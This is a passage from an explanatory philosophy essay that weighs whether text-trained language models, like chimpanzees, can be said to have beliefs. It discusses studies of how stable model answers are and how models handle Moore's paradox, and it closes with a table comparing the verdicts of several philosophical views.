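It therefore matters how much the answers vary, especially since Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits, which are fairly stable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of animals or people. They base this on how easily a change of prompt alters what a model seems to believe, not on a measured comparison with animals. A chimpanzee that has seen someone hide a banana doesn't usually forget where it is when someone nearby starts talking.

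Smolin and Wilder measured one kind of instability. They had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just produced. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually still helped somewhat to predict answers that followed another.

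Attributing beliefs to a text-trained model requires deciding who the believer is, a question that doesn't come up with chimpanzees. One model can be in thousands of conversations at once. In one, it may have reasoned that a certain player is the werewolf, and in another that he isn't. It seems better to credit each conversation with its own belief than to credit the model with both. The belief would then last only as long as the conversation. Beliefs could still belong to the model as a whole when its answers hardly vary between conversations, as with the capital of France.

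### It is raining, but I don't believe it

People who believe that it is raining don't say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that this sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, but that it is still absurd to assert. By asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does.

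In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether 12 language models understand this. They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said something like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether what she said made sense. They used 200 such statements and compared them with harmless sentences ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than the harmless ones and more often than the contradictions, as people do.

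Rewording Moore's sentences didn't generally make them more acceptable to the models, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. In another test, a teacher had asked Robin to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment of her own. Moore's sentences make sense in this setting because Robin isn't vouching for the line she reads. When the models could reason before answering, they accepted these sentences 53 percentage points more often than without the classroom setting. Acceptance of the harmless sentences rose by only 6 points, so the models weren't just more lenient about anything said in a classroom.

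Zheng and colleagues then examined how the models arrive at these judgments. They described 12 situations Robin might be in and asked how likely she was to say the sentence in each. Separately, they asked how likely she was to have been in each situation, given that she had said it. Someone who understands the sentence by thinking about the speaker should give consistent answers to the two questions. In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most of the models judged that she would say the walkway was not safe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when told that she had said this, they tended to include the walkway case among the situations she might be in.

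Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. When a model had judged that Robin would not say the sentence in a given situation, it later accepted that situation as a possible explanation for her saying it between 27% and 58% of the time, depending on the model family. The written reasoning of some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't work it out from what the speaker believes. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that larger models may behave differently. People might also show some mismatch, since someone who hears a very odd remark will look for the least unlikely explanation.

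The study concerns the concept of belief, which matters to Davidson, and doesn't test whether models believe anything. If the models' judgments about Robin come from a rule they have read, there is more reason to doubt that they have the concept. But this gives people who think dogs have beliefs no reason to deny that models do, because a dog would do far worse on Moore's paradox.

### Brains and living bodies

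John Searle also credits animals with beliefs, but on grounds that exclude models. He holds that a belief is a conscious state produced by the biochemistry of a brain. He argues that stimulating our own eyes and ears causes experiences, so when we see that dogs have similar organs, we infer that they have experiences too. We also can't make sense of a dog that keeps barking up a tree unless we suppose it thinks the cat is up there. Without the right biology, however, such behavior would not be evidence of belief. Searle argued in 1980 that a program could pass Turing's test without understanding anything, and Allen reports that he considered any beliefs we ascribe to such a program at best metaphorical and derived from the people who use it.

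On Searle's view, no result like Smolin and Wilder's could show that a model has beliefs. But his view also makes animals harder to judge than he supposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how similar to a human brain an animal's brain has to be. We can't settle this by looking at what the animal does, because Searle says behavior is relevant only if the right kind of brain process causes it, and we are trying to find out whether it does.

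Andrews and Radenovic describe another view, which ties belief to being alive. Evan Thompson and others hold that even a single cell keeps itself going by taking in some molecules and ignoring others, so some things around it matter to it. Sugar has a meaning for the bacterium *E. coli* much as a buried bone has a meaning for Fido. Andrews and Radenovic conclude that the bacterium has beliefs about sugar. A text-trained model doesn't keep itself alive, and nothing it reads is food or poison to it, so on this view it presumably has no beliefs. It is odd that a bacterium would have beliefs about sugar when a system that can explain sugar's chemistry has none. A critic could fairly say that this view uses "belief" for something much simpler than what Davidson denied to animals.

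### The verdicts compared

A chimpanzee perceives things, wants things, learns from its mistakes, behaves in fairly stable ways and has a living brain much like ours. Philosophers can therefore agree that it has beliefs even if they disagree about which of these features matter for belief. A text-trained model has only some of these features, so the same philosophers have to disagree about whether it has beliefs.

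In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the view. Defenders of the view have given the other verdicts themselves, even if only about animals or computer programs in general.

| View | What makes something a believer | Chimpanzee | Text-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Having the concept of belief, which requires language | No | No* |
| Fodor, Carruthers | Inner states with the causes and effects of beliefs | Yes | In part, since it has little that resembles perception or desire* |
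| Starzak and Newen | Flexible use of information, which comes in degrees | Yes* | To some degree* |
| Millikan, Dretske | States whose history of selection or learning fixes what they are about | Yes* | Doubtful if it has learned only to predict text*, but Mollo and Millière say yes for some models that people's feedback has shaped |
| Dennett | Behavior that others predict well by ascribing beliefs | Yes | Yes, if it is capable enough* |
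| Marcus | Being disposed to act as if something were so, given one's desires and needs | Yes | Probably not* |
| Schwitzgebel | Matching the pattern of action and feeling that goes with a belief | Yes* | In between* |
| Searle | Conscious states that a brain produces | Yes | No |
| Thompson | Being a living thing to which its surroundings matter | Yes* | No* |
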